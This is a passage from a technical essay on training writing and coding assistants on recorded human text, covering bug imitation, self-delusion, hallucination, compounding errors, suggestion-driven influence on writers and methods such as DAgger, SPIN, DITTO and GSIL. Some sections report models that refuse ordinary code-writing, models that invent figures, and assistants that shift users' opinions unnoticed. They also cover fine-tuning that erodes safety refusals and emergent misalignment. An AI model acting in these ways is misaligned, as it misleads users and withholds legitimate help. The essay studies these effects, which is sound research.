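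Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, could better distinguish these explanations because they used models whose training code is largely public. They checked whether that code contained each version of 16,899 pairs of a bug and its correction. It contained neither version for 67% of the pairs, only the correction for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%. They then had each model complete the line five times. In all four groups, the models reproduced the bug exactly more often than the correction, and the gap was largest where the training code contained only the bug. Having only the correction in the training code helped little.

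Memorization makes the problem worse but does not fully explain it, since the models also assigned higher probability to bugs that were apparently absent from their training data than to the corrections. The bugs got past the original programmers and often their reviewers, so they probably look like ordinary code. Length may also contribute, because the corrections tend to be longer and a longer line is harder to reproduce exactly. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the least probable token in each version, the correction scored higher in at least 68% of pairs for every model. Generating several candidates and choosing among them by this measure might therefore avoid some bugs, but it would take more computation.

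Much more capable systems still commonly write insecure code. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in 48% to 62% of the outputs of seven models, and in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) the best of six frontier coding agents wrote code that was both functional and secure on only 25% of 450 tasks. Neither benchmark traces the vulnerabilities to human code, so it is unclear from these results how many came from imitation.

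### Knowledge that is missing from the prefix

Correct recordings can also train an assistant to make false statements. Suppose a program reads a car's speed from a sensor, and the programmer knows from the manual whether the sensor reports km/h or m/s. Sensors are split evenly between the two units, and programmers who note the unit in a comment get it right 95% of the time. The manual is not in the file, so the model can do no better than give `# km/h` and `# m/s` each a probability of 1/2.

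Those probabilities match the recordings exactly, but an assistant that samples from them names the wrong unit half the time, ten times as often as the programmers did. It also states the unit without hedging, as the programmers did, because they had the manual open and no reason to write "unit unknown".

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that the error then spreads to whatever the model writes next. In the recordings, the sensor's unit caused the comment, so the comment is good evidence of the unit. After reading `# m/s`, the model should give m/s a probability of 0.95 and continue with, say, a speed limit of 33 instead of 120. But if the model wrote the comment itself, nothing connects the comment to the sensor, and the probability is still 1/2. A model trained only on recordings has never needed to distinguish these cases, so it continues as if someone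 who had read the manual wrote the comment.

Later evidence may not correct it. Suppose the programmer accepts `# m/s` without checking and then types a sample reading of 90. Say that such a reading turns up with a probability of 0.8 if the sensor uses km/h and 0.2 if it uses m/s. If a programmer with the manual had written the comment, the probability of m/s would be

(0.5 × 0.95 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.83.

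If the assistant wrote it, the factors 0.95 and 0.05 have to go, because they describe how a knowledgeable writer chooses a comment:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20.

The reading is strong evidence for km/h, but the model still favours m/s by almost five to one. In causal terms, the model should condition on text that other people wrote and treat its own text as an intervention, which can have effects but is not evidence about what came before. Ortega and colleagues use the term "self-delusions" for the errors that result when a model treats its own text as evidence.

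Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated gambling game. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best chooses it in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%. An imitator has an exact mathematical model of the expert's behaviour but doesn't know which machine is best, and plays for 20 rounds. In three games, the imitator counts its own choices as evidence. It settles on the best machine in one of them. In another it plays the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20, although that machine pays only five times, and in the last it mostly plays a different wrong machine. In three other games, it learns only from the payouts and ends up playing mainly the best machine. Six games are an illustration rather than a statistical test, but because the model of the expert is exact, the failures can't be due to poor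 training or a shortage of data.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the assistant act during training, ask the expert what she would have done at that point, and train the assistant on her answer. This requires an expert who has the missing information and is available throughout training, which gives up the main advantage of recorded text. They wrote that learning the right behaviour from recordings alone was an open problem. More recordings would not help, because none of them would show what this writer, with this sensor, would have done after the assistant's comment.

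An easier remedy is to put the missing information into the prefix. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem becomes small when the model's input largely reveals what the expert knew. If the developer includes the sensor's manual both in training and when the assistant runs, the unit is no longer hidden. However, this makes the input longer for every suggestion, and the developer can't include what only the programmer knows.

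Ellis and colleagues' method avoids some of these errors by leaving uncertain text to the user. At their stricter threshold, the training example ends before a unit with a probability of 1/2. But if most sensors use the same unit, the example can continue past it, and the assistant then learns to write that unit for the other sensors too.

### Facts the model has not learned

The unit in the last example varies between sensors, so a model can't memorize it. Other missing knowledge is the same in every example. If all of a company's programmers report errors with `report_fault`, a model can learn the name by training on their files. But until it does, each example also rewards it for producing a specific name it has no basis for. The assistant could carry this habit over to other companies' code and invent names there.

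In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) used factual questions that models had to answer from memory, and varied the share of fine-tuning examples containing facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion. The researchers conclude that language models acquire most of their facts in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts.

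*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two later findings on how the damage spreads. Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in training. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. In a coding assistant, the first effect would produce plausible names for functions that don't exist, and the second would put `report_fault` into projects that have never used it. These examples are extrapolations, because most of this research uses questions without reference text, whereas a completion assistant usually has the surrounding code.

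One remedy is to stop training once the model has learned the familiar examples, which it learns faster than the new facts. Another is to leave out the examples that contain new facts. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites research in which training on facts the model was already likely to get right gave better accuracy than training on everything.

The drawback is that the assistant doesn't learn the new facts, which may be the reason for training on a company's code in the first place. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary imitation raised accuracy on factual questions, but weighting each token by its probability, which nearly ignores unfamiliar text, did not. A developer can avoid this tradeoff by looking up the definition of `report_fault` when the assistant runs and adding it to the prefix. If the training prefixes also contain the definitions, the model only has to learn how to use them.

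### Requests that nobody refused

Chatbots learn to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, but people writing emails and programs rarely have reason to refuse anything. A completion assistant would usually decline by suggesting nothing, and recorded text contains few examples of that either, because more text follows at every position except the end.

Imitation training can weaken refusals even when the data contains no harmful requests. On a harmless prefix, the model already gives a refusal almost no probability, so training can barely lower it further. The larger updates make the helpful continuation more likely, and they change weights that the model also uses to respond to harmful requests. Nothing in the loss preserves its earlier responses to those requests.

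*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on common, harmless datasets weakened their safety training, though less than deliberate attacks did. One of the datasets was Dolly, whose instructions and answers were written by people, so the result is relevant to training on recorded text. But Dolly's examples all show someone following an instruction. Ordinary documents are not addressed to an assistant, and training on them could have a different effect.

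*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing ordinary text. Vetter and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or subtly harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly in general. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the parts of a model linked to such behaviour. Many of the pages they found were about villains and domination. A language model removed web clutter from these pages and wrote a prompt to go with each. Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on 500 or 1,000 of these pairs and asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each.

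| Training text | Model | Highest share of misaligned answers | Incoherent answers in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages, tidied | Gemma 2 9B | 3.33% | 40.42% |
| Human-written pages, tidied | Gemma 3 27B | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Human-written pages, tidied | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.67% | 79.17% |
| Model-written answers based on such pages | Gemma 2 9B | 10.83% | 5.00% |
| Model-written answers based on such pages | Gemma 3 27B | 10.42% | 9.58% |

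(Llama had the same highest share, 1.67%, in another run with 58.75% incoherent answers.)

The human-written pages mainly made the models worse at answering questions, and pages chosen at random had much the same effect. When Vetter and colleagues trained on the untidied pages, the output often resembled web text instead of answers. They suggest that the pages don't fit the question-and-answer format these models use. It is encouraging that even text about villains did not reliably produce a malicious assistant, but a model that has started to continue web pages again may also have lost other parts of its assistant training. Vetter and colleagues did not measure whether it would still refuse a harmful request.

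*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a similar pattern in earlier experiments on human data, which included 6,000 vulnerable and 6,000 secure functions from real code. Misalignment rose together with incoherence, which the paper describes as probably a different effect from the one synthetic data produces. Both decreased when a model lightly rewrote the human text before training. Rewriting may therefore help, but the assistant then learns another model's wording instead of the writers', which defeats much of the purpose of using recordings.

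A more direct defence is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data, which Vetter and colleagues mention as one of several proposals against emergent misalignment. To preserve refusals this way, someone has to decide which requests the assistant should decline and supply suitable responses, which are demonstrations rather than recorded text. With too many of these, the assistant may also start refusing reasonable requests.

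### Can filtering solve these problems?

One obvious response is to train only on good recordings. The results of Improta and colleagues support this for common coding faults, and GitHub also got better models from a smaller, more selective set of edits. Filtering requires far less human work than labelling suggestions. Improta and colleagues applied 686 rules to 4.4 million functions, then checked a sample of 400 reported issues by hand and found that 97.75% were real. The filter also judges the writers' text rather than the assistant's output, so it isn't preference feedback.

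A filtering rule is still a judgement of quality, and its author may disagree with the user. In one of Improta and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for a function that hashes a vehicle's listing number, turning it into a code of fixed length. The model trained on all the data uses MD5, an old hashing method, and the one trained on filtered data uses the newer SHA-256. Semgrep flags MD5 because it is unsafe for cryptographic signatures. But a listing number may not need that protection, and if the company's database already contains MD5 codes, the SHA-256 codes would not match them.

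Rules also miss faults that depend on what the code is for. The averaging function that fails on an empty list contains no forbidden pattern, and it is correct if the list can never be empty. A language model could judge such cases in context, but it also makes mistakes. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) found that several code models, and a version of Claude, were poor at recognizing vulnerable code when asked directly. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), a judge model without special training was tested on SVEN, a dataset that pairs vulnerable code with secure versions. It found 64% of the vulnerable functions, and 66% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable.

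Those figures would be worse on ordinary code, where vulnerable functions are much rarer than in SVEN. Suppose 50 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable and the judge makes errors at the same rates. It would remove 32 of the 50, along with about 313 of the 950 secure ones. The share of vulnerable functions would fall only from 5% to 2.7%, and the developer would lose a third of the secure functions. A better judge would remove fewer secure functions, and the 2026 paper trains one for this purpose, but that training requires examples already labelled as vulnerable or secure.

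Even a filter that judged quality perfectly would leave the other faults in place. It would keep the comment about the sensor's unit because the comment is accurate, and `report_fault` because it is the right function to call. Removing these would require filtering out what the model doesn't know, which would discard much of the text that makes a company's recordings worth having. A filter would also find almost no refusals to select, because people rarely wrote them.

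## What changes once the assistant's suggestions enter the text

In most recorded text, the same person wrote the prefix and the continuation. Once a user accepts a suggestion, the next prefix contains the assistant's text as well as her own. Ellis and colleagues include accepted suggestions in their model of how assistance works, but every prefix in their training set comes from a program with a single author. If the accepted suggestions in their user study were of average length, each participant kept roughly 570 characters of Empower's text and 1,430 of the untrained assistant's.

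An assistant trained only on single-author text may continue poorly when the text contains its own mistakes. Seeing its suggestions may also change what the person writes.

### How mistakes compound

Suppose a programmer is labelling a column of sensor readings, and every label should be km/h. A simple model that chooses between two units copies the one from the line above, but once in 100 lines it writes the other. On recorded text it makes one mistake per 100 lines, because the line above is always right. When it writes the column itself, it copies its own mistake, so the labels stay wrong until another mistake switches the unit back.

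In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a limit on this kind of damage. Let ε be the model's average chance of a mistake per step in situations that the person it imitates would reach, and let *T* be the number of steps. The chance of making any mistake is then at most *T*ε. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, a mistake can add at most *T* to the total loss, so the model's expected total loss exceeds the person's by at most *T*²ε.

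Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that in some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of the length. They cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which the expected number of mistakes is

*T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*T*+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

The column of units follows the same formula. With ε = 0.01, it gives:

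| Lines | Expected mistakes if the line above is always right | Expected mistakes if the model writes every line | Upper limit, *T*²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |

A completion assistant seldom writes 100 lines before anyone looks at them. If it suggests 10 lines at a time and the programmer corrects the units before the next suggestion, the expected number of mistakes falls from 29 to about five. But she has to check each suggestion, and some of the programmers Mozannar and colleagues studied accepted code intending to check it later.

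### Asking a person for corrections

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains a model on an expert's recordings and then lets the model act on its own. The expert says what she would have done in each situation the model reached, and the developer adds these answers to the data and trains again. Over several rounds, the data grow to include the situations that follow the model's own mistakes.

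One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track. A controller trained only on a human player's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the controller never fell off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so had never demonstrated how to get unstuck.

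DAgger's guarantee depends on how quickly the expert could recover from a mistake. Suppose one mistake adds at most *u* to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards, and the model errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself. The extra loss over *T* steps is then at most *uT*ε. A programmer who took over the column of readings would return to km/h on the next line, so *u* is 1, and an ε of 0.01 would mean one mistake in 100 lines instead of 29 mistakes. To reach that error rate in its own text, the model would have to learn to look further up the column than the line above.

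The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so its corrections required only computation. For a writing assistant, a person would have to read drafts that contain the assistant's mistakes, write what she would put next, and repeat this after each round of training. Ortega and colleagues' remedy for models that treat their own text as evidence requires the same work. Zed avoids this work by using a larger model's answers instead of a person's.

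### When length does not matter

Longer texts do not always make imitation less reliable. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues on imitation training with the usual logarithmic loss. It uses the Hellinger distance *D*, which compares the probabilities that the writers and the model give to whole continuations:

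*D*² = Σ_y (√*q*(*y*) − √*p*(*y*))².

Here *q* is the writers' distribution and *p* is the model's, and the distance is zero if they are identical. Suppose one of *N* candidate models matches the writers exactly, and training selects the candidate that gives *n* independent recordings the highest probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

*D*² ≤ 2 ln(*N*/δ) / *n*.

The length of the text does not appear in this formula. If each continuation receives one quality score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most *D* below the writers'. With a million candidates, 100,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.018, whether the continuations have 10 tokens or 10,000. (The theory extends to models with continuous weights, though the numbers for a real language model would be different.)

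The column of units shows why length can be harmless. A model with a 1% chance of error on each line gives a correct 100-line column a probability of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, while a model that never errs gives it a probability of 1. Over ten such columns, the first model's probability falls to about 0.00004, so the columns are strong evidence against it in training. Small error rates do more harm in longer texts, but they are also easier to detect there. The classical bound takes the error rate as given, so it doesn't account for this easier detection.

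The result requires that the candidates include an exact match for the writers, and that the number of candidates does not grow with the length of the text. Language models use the same weights at every position, which helps meet the second requirement. The guarantee is for the logarithmic loss, so it does not cover DFT, which weights each token by its probability.

When no candidate model matches the writers exactly, error can again grow with the length of the text. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in some problems, training on the logarithmic loss selects a model whose squared distance from the writers grows in proportion to length until it reaches a constant, even though a good model is available. They also show that every method based on a sum of per-token losses can have this problem, including the methods used in interactive imitation learning, so corrections from an expert do not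 remove it. Some methods avoid it in theory, but they are impractical to compute.

A language model has limited capacity and probably never matches its writers exactly, so the length-free guarantee is at best approximate. The guarantee also applies only to quality as judged from the prefix and the continuation, so it doesn't rule out errors from missing knowledge, such as the wrong sensor unit.

The guarantee also assumes that the prefixes come from the same source in training and in use. If the assistant matched the recorded writing perfectly, an accepted suggestion would look like something a person might have written, so the next prefix might still be typical of the recordings. But users don't accept suggestions at random, and a suggestion can change what they write next.

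### How suggestions change what people write

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive text encourages predictable writing*, compared image captions that people wrote using different kinds of predictive text. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted. Harvard SEAS's *predictive text systems change what we write* describes the results as "more succinct, more predictable and less colorful (literally)".

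Colour words can disappear from captions even if every suggestion is reasonable. Suppose someone has typed "a" and is about to write "red train". The system suggests "train", she accepts it, and she never writes "red". She wanted the suggested word, but it came one word too early. A model trained on many captions could correctly give "train" a high probability after "a", because many people write "a train".

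Suggestions can also affect the tone of a text. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos reported in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018) that when suggestions are slanted in sentiment, the slant carries over into people's writing.

Other experiments concern opinions. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which an assistant that favoured one side of an issue shifted both what people wrote and the attitudes they expressed afterwards, often without their noticing. To find out how this happens, Bhat and colleagues asked participants to write about the effect of social media on society with a GPT-3-based assistant that argued either for or against social media. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause.

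Nineteen participants then watched replays of their sessions and explained what they had been thinking. Reading and judging suggestions had become a central part of their writing. Suggestions often appeared before participants had finished working out their own ideas, so the suggestions gave them a direction, which they then elaborated. Participants still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

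The researchers also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. When writers saw suggestions on a topic, their essays were much more likely to include it, even after the analysis accounted for text they had accepted directly. This suggests that suggestions also influence the words people type themselves. But the assistant based its suggestions on the text so far, so some of the association may come from writers who were already moving towards a topic and prompted suggestions about it. The assistant was also deliberately one-sided, to make its influence easier to observe. Bhat and colleagues argue that people respond to less obvious biases in the same way, but their experiment does not measure how large the effect would be with an ordinary assistant.

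How much people rely on an assistant also depends on what they believe about it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) used inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o and found that people relied on the AI less when it was framed as having values. Two users who see the same suggestion in the same text might therefore respond to it differently.

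Programmers change their behaviour too. JetBrains, which makes code editors, compared groups of 1,740 and 1,771 Kotlin programmers to test a small model that decides when its assistant should generate a suggestion. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report that they set the model to block about 20% of requests, but suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. They conclude that users changed how they worked with the assistant, which created more occasions for suggestions. If the model did block 20%, these occasions rose by about 8%. The researchers did not measure how the programmers' code changed.

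Text that someone wrote alone doesn't show what they would write with an assistant. Suppose a programmer writing a function to average a list of numbers pauses after the first line, thinks of empty lists, and adds a check. If the assistant had suggested `return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)` during that pause, she might have accepted it and never thought of the problem. Another programmer might never add the check alone but would gladly accept a suggestion that contained it. Unaided code shows how often people add the check by themselves, but not how they would respond to either suggestion.

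### When accepted suggestions become training data

A developer could record people while they use an assistant, so that the training prefixes resemble the ones the assistant is given in use. But the recorded continuations would then also contain accepted suggestions, which imitation training treats as the writer's own choices. If a user accepts a suggestion without noticing a bug in it, the next model learns to reproduce the bug as if the user had written it.

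De Moor and colleagues had a related problem with acceptance labels. To train new models that control suggestions, they have to turn off the existing ones, which would otherwise bias the labels. They have less data for the model that hides poor suggestions, because turning off the existing version makes the assistant noticeably worse for users.

Recorded text is harder to protect in this way. A company can turn off its own assistant for some users, but it can't control other companies' assistants or identify every accepted suggestion in an old repository. GitHub's 2026 policy allows the company to train on accepted suggestions.

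Bhat and colleagues warn that developers are likely to train models on text written with AI, which could entrench biases over time. Their experiment covers individual writing sessions, not the training of another model on the resulting text. To see what such a loop would require, suppose that 75% of programmers working alone write the averaging function without checking for an empty list. With an assistant, a quarter of programmers accept whatever it proposes at that point, and the rest write what they would have written alone. The developer trains each new model on the code written with the previous one.

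| How the assistant and the programmers behave | Working alone | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant samples from its probabilities | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Assistant always proposes the most probable version | 75% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Same assistant, and programmers adopt the habits in the recordings | 75% | 81% | 86% | 89% |

(Each figure is the share of programmers who skip the check.)

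An assistant that suggests each version as often as the writers used it does not change the share. One that always suggests the most common version raises the share once, to 81%, where it stays as long as most programmers continue to decide for themselves. The share keeps rising only if their unaided habits also change. Jakesch and colleagues found changes in attitudes that make this plausible for opinions, but their finding does not show whether programmers change their habits in this way.

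Even a single shift could affect Empower. When the probability of skipping the check is 75%, its negative log-likelihood is 0.42 bits, which is above the threshold of 0.32 bits, so the training example ends before the decision. At 81%, it is 0.30 bits, which is below the threshold. If the developer fits the likelihood estimator to the new recordings, the example can continue past the decision, and the assistant learns to skip the check for the user. An assistant trained at the stricter threshold would have left this decision to the programmers and would not have caused the shift, but the recordings may come from people who used a different assistant.

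If the recorder labels the source of each edit, the developer can keep accepted suggestions in the prefix but leave them out of the loss. The model then learns only from what the user typed, including how she continued or corrected the assistant's text. This provides some of the corrections that DAgger needs without asking anyone for them. However, it covers only suggestions that users accepted, and if a user missed an error, her continuation may build on it.

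Bhat and colleagues found that suggestions also influence the words people type themselves, and leaving out accepted text doesn't remove that influence. To measure it, a developer could randomly turn off the assistant for some users and compare what the two groups write. The group without the assistant would also supply unaided text for training, but those users would go without suggestions during the test.

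## Getting a negative signal from the same text

Imitation training doesn't evaluate the model's own outputs, so it cannot label any particular one as bad. GitHub addressed this with a second model that grades proposed edits. Several research groups instead have the model respond to a prompt or prefix, then compare its response with what a person wrote, using the human text as the standard.

### Human text as the preferred answer

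Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method called SPIN. It starts from a model that has already had imitation training. For each prompt *x* in the training data, the model writes a response *y*′. SPIN treats the human response *y* as preferred and *y*′ as rejected, and trains a new model *p* to minimize

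L = log(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = λ log(*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*_old(*y* | *x*)) − λ log(*p*(*y*′ | *x*) / *p*_old(*y*′ | *x*)).

Here *p*_old is the model that wrote *y*′, and λ is a positive constant. The margin *d* grows as the human response becomes more probable relative to the model's. In the next round, the trained model replaces *p*_old and writes new responses. The loss has the same form as in DPO, but nobody has to compare the two responses.

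Suppose the recorded text after `count` is `+=`, and the model happens to write `=`, which is equally good. Before the first step *d* is 0, and the gradient raises the logit of `+=` by λ/2 and lowers the logit of `=` by λ/2, whatever their probabilities. With λ = 1, the pushes are:

| Next token | Probability | Imitation | SPIN, if the model wrote `=` | SPIN, averaged over the model's samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
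| `+=` (recorded) | 0.20 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.40 |
| `=` (equally good) | 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| everything else | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.15 |

On average, SPIN's first step is exactly half of an imitation step. This holds for any model, because the average of ∇log *p*(*y*′) over a model's own samples is zero. The rejected responses matter only once the new model has moved away from *p*_old. SPIN then concentrates on the pairs with the smallest margins. At a margin of *d* = 2, the push has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.12.

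SPIN also has much the same target as imitation. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the model can represent the result, a complete round of training makes the probability of each response proportional to *p*_old × (*q*/*p*_old)^(1/λ). Here *p*_old is the response's probability before the round, and *q* is the share of writers who gave that response. When λ = 1, this equals *q*, as in imitation. Any advantage over imitation must therefore come from how a real model, which can't match the writers exactly, approaches that target.

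Chen and colleagues started with Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model that had completed one pass of imitation training on 200,000 dialogues, and used SPIN to train it further on 50,000 of them. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with each round adding less than the one before. In a separate comparison, two extra passes of imitation training added at most about 1%. From the second round on, the SPIN-trained model also outscored a version of Zephyr trained with DPO on about 62,000 response pairs that GPT-4 had judged.

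The preferred responses that Chen and colleagues describe as human come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. One prompt asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The preferred response begins with a disclaimer about lacking current data and then names buses. Zephyr's own response gave precise percentages, such as 55% for cars, which it had probably made up. After one round of SPIN, it left out the percentages and opened with a similar disclaimer. A stronger model had written the preferred responses, so most of them were probably better than Zephyr's, but we can't assume the same of ordinary recorded text.

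Suppose a programmer writes `return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)` without first checking for an empty list, and the model, which gave that check a probability of 0.15, happens to write it. SPIN then treats the bug as the preferred text and lowers the logit of the check by 0.5, whereas imitation would lower it by 0.15. If the programmer had written the check and the model had written the bug, the same procedure would give a useful correction. SPIN therefore depends on the writers being better than the model more often than not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human data caps the model's performance.

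### Learning from fewer than ten texts

It is safer to prefer the human text if the aim is to write like a particular person. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Show, Don't Tell*, developed DITTO for users who supply fewer than ten examples of their writing. Plain imitation tends to overfit so few texts, so DITTO turns them into a larger set of comparisons:

1. The developer briefly trains the model to imitate the user's texts.
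2. The model writes several alternatives to each text.
3. The developer applies DPO to a mixture of pairs. In 70% of them, the user's text is preferred to one from the current model. In 20%, it is preferred to one from an earlier version. In the remaining 10%, a later version's text is preferred to an earlier version's.
4. The updated model writes new alternatives, and the process repeats.

Pairing two model texts relies on the model improving with each round. Shaikh and colleagues found that it usually does, but they can't guarantee it. DITTO measures every change against the model from step 1, whereas SPIN updates this reference model each round. When the researchers updated DITTO's reference model each round too, its win rate in one test fell from 70.1% to 45.8%.

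They tested DITTO on the existing writing of 20 authors, using seven texts from each for training. GPT-4 read another text by the author and chose which of two generated texts resembled it more. In a separate study, 16 people wrote two emails for each of two tasks, then made 320 choices between emails that different methods had produced for other tasks. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won. DITTO, imitation and SPIN all used the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral.

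| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | 16-person study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 72.1 |
| Imitation | 56.8 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 | not tested |
| GPT-4, with the user's texts in its prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4, with instructions the user wrote | not tested | not tested | 44.2 |
| GPT-4, without examples | 31.9 | 19.4 | 25.0 |

The averages combine very different results for individual authors. Imitation won 18% of its comparisons for one author of emails and blog posts and 86% for another. The 16-person study also used demonstrations rather than recorded text. Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they often changed nearly half of it.

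In another test, one of the researchers labelled 500 pairs of model outputs. DPO on those pairs was still less effective than DITTO with four of that researcher's own texts. This is weak evidence, because the test involved only one person, who had helped develop the method.

Shaikh and colleagues also prove that DITTO can, under certain conditions, produce better text than the user does. This is hard to reconcile with how DITTO forms its pairs, which assumes that no model's text is better than the user's on average. If the model's text does become better, some of the pairs mark the worse text as preferred.

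The researchers do not know whether DITTO changes a model's values or only its style. Models trained on someone's writing sometimes refused to write code. Training on seven texts took 15 minutes, compared with two for imitation, mostly because the model has to generate its alternatives.

### Telling human text from model text

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains what people did, then trains a model to earn it. Many rewards fit the same texts. For example, if every text earned the same reward, whatever people wrote would be optimal. The developer must therefore add an assumption to choose among them. A common one, as Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, is that a classifier can distinguish people's output from the model's.

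If the classifier is perfect and is trained on equal numbers of human and model texts, its log-odds that a text is human are log(*q*(*y*)/*p*_old(*y*)), which can serve as the reward. The reward is positive for texts that people write more often than the model does and negative for texts that the model writes more often.

Xiao and colleagues, whose method is called GSIL, avoid training a separate classifier. They use the change in the language model's own probabilities as the classifier's score:

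*f*(*y*) = β log(*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*_old(*y* | *x*)) + γ.

The constant β controls the scale, and a larger γ gives more weight to human text. With σ(*f*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), the loss for a human text *y* and a model text *y*′ is

L = −log σ(*f*(*y*)) − log(1 − σ(*f*(*y*′))).

SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between the two texts' scores, whereas GSIL scores each text separately. Suppose training halves the probability of the human text and cuts the probability of the model's text to an eighth. With λ = 1, SPIN's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, just as it would if the human text kept its probability and the model's text dropped to a quarter of its original probability. With β = 1 and γ = 0, GSIL's loss is 1.22 in the first case and 0.92 in the second.

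The difference matters because any probability that both texts lose goes to other text, which may be worse than either. Xiao and colleagues found that human text did become less probable during SPIN training and more probable with GSIL. GSIL also scored higher in their tests, which again used Zephyr:

| Benchmark | Imitation | SPIN | GSIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 40.4 | 54.0 | 55.4 |
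| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.1 | 28.6 | 31.8 |
| HumanEval (short Python tasks) | 26.8 | 31.7 | 36.6 |

Two more rounds raised the HumanEval score to 42.2 but lowered the GSM8K score to 30.5. GSIL requires no new preference labels, but this experiment benefited from existing ones, because the training data were the chosen responses from a preference dataset, with the worse response in each pair already removed.

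On a second preference dataset, GPT-4 preferred GSIL's responses to the dataset's chosen responses about 60% of the time. If those judgements are right, another round of training would treat the better response as the rejected one in most pairs.

A classifier can also rely on differences that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose 90% of a company's programmers use double quotation marks, which work the same as single ones in Python, but the model uses them only 10% of the time. Suppose also that 40% of the programmers check for an empty list, compared with 30% of the model's samples. The reward is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 for double quotation marks but only ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 for the check. Training would therefore change the quotation marks long before it did much about the missing check. It could even teach the model to make typing errors, since people make more of them than models do.

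Repeating the procedure can help. Once the model uses double quotation marks as often as the programmers do, the classifier can no longer use them to identify human text and has to rely on other differences. But each round requires new samples and more training, and superficial differences between people and models may outnumber the important ones. The quotation marks are still worth learning if the assistant should match a user's style.

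### Rewarding similarity to the human text

A developer can also grade each attempt by how close it comes to the human text. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne et al., 2025) applied this to bug fixes from GitHub. The model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, receives a bug report and the complete contents of the relevant files, reasons about the problem, and proposes a change. A wrongly formatted answer gets a reward of −1. Otherwise the reward is the similarity between the model's change and the one people merged, scored from 0 to 1 by a standard Python text-comparison function.

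The model makes 16 attempts at each bug, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for that bug. It makes attempts with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. Kunkle's experiment at Zed instead trains on the nearest prediction and does not make the others less probable.

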